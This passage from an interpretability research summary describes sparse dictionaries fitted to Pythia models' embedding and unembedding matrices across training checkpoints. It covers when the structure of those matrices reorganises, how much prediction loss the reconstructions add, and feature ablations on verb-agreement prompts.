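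The timing of the reorganisation is much more stable. It fell between steps 512 and 1,600 in 20 of 21 Pythia dictionaries with different widths, sparsity levels and seeds, and in the next period in the other. Tests without a dictionary also point to early change. He and colleagues trained probes directly on Pythia-160M's rows to recognise 35 categories of words, such as nouns for animals. Median accuracy rose from chance at step 0 to 87% at the end of training, and all 35 categories were detectable by step 1,000. When they kept variants such as "dog" and "Dog" in the same half of the test, 34 categories were still detectable by then.

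*Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou, 2025) found a similar pattern in Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B by comparing distances between tokens' vectors with measures of meaning and grammar. Frequent words and function words such as "the" reached their final vectors sooner, while rarer words kept traces of their random starting values. Those traces could be one reason some features of the early matrix fade slowly instead of disappearing.

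### What the dictionary leaves out

The method doesn't directly show how a model's layers process text. The release page includes dictionaries for the input matrix, which converts tokens to vectors, but none for the layers. Other methods can decompose the layers' weights, but unlike this one, they need text. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) decomposes all 72 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 small, but only for the finished model. It uses 2 billion tokens, more than Ge and colleagues used for a crosscoder.

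Even for the unembedding matrix, the dictionary loses information that matters for predictions. He et al. replaced the matrix with its reconstruction and measured the effect on text in English, Russian and Chinese. For Pythia-1B, the most likely token stayed the same in 70% of cases and the loss rose by 0.23 nats. For Pythia-6.9B, the figures were 69% and 0.35 nats. The narrower Pythia-160M dictionary explained 78% of the variance but raised the loss by 3.76 nats, which cuts the probability of the correct token by a factor of about 43. The effect on predictions was least stable before step 2,000, the period of most interest.

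The same problem appears when the dictionary covers a single model. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted SAEs to the unembedding matrices of finished models, which took 6 to 12 hours each on an A40 GPU. The reconstructed matrix of Gemma-4-E2B captured most of the variance in the rows but kept the top token in only 33% of cases, even though the loss included a term to preserve the score of the most likely token. They also found that tokens grouped under one feature could be spread over several features in a dictionary trained with another seed, so fitting weights doesn't remove the need for a second seed.

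Some changes in the rows don't affect predictions. The model multiplies each entry of the activation by a learned number before applying the unembedding matrix. Doubling one of these numbers and halving the matching column of the matrix changes the rows but leaves every score the same. Centring the rows and rescaling them all by a single factor can't remove such changes, so they may look like development in the dictionary.

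Finding out what the features do for the model also requires text. He and colleagues ran Pythia-1B's step 1,000 checkpoint on verb agreement prompts and scored the answers with the reconstructed final matrix, which gave 90% accuracy. Removing the eight features that most favoured the correct verb lowered accuracy to 49%, while removing eight comparable random features gave 93%. Keeping only the eight gave 94%. They had selected these features on a separate half of the prompts, so a small group of features does seem to distinguish correct verbs from incorrect ones. They found no such group for naming the recipient of a gift, but accuracy on that task was below chance even with every feature in place.

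A dictionary built from the unembedding matrix alone might still help with reading activations. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) derives a dictionary of 16,000 concepts from a finished model's matrix, with no training or text. In tests that classified documents using a small number of features, the dictionary kept 92–100% of the above-chance accuracy of a Gemma Scope SAE of similar width. Building such a dictionary at every checkpoint would take little compute, but it may work poorly early in training, when the matrix's rows are still close to random.
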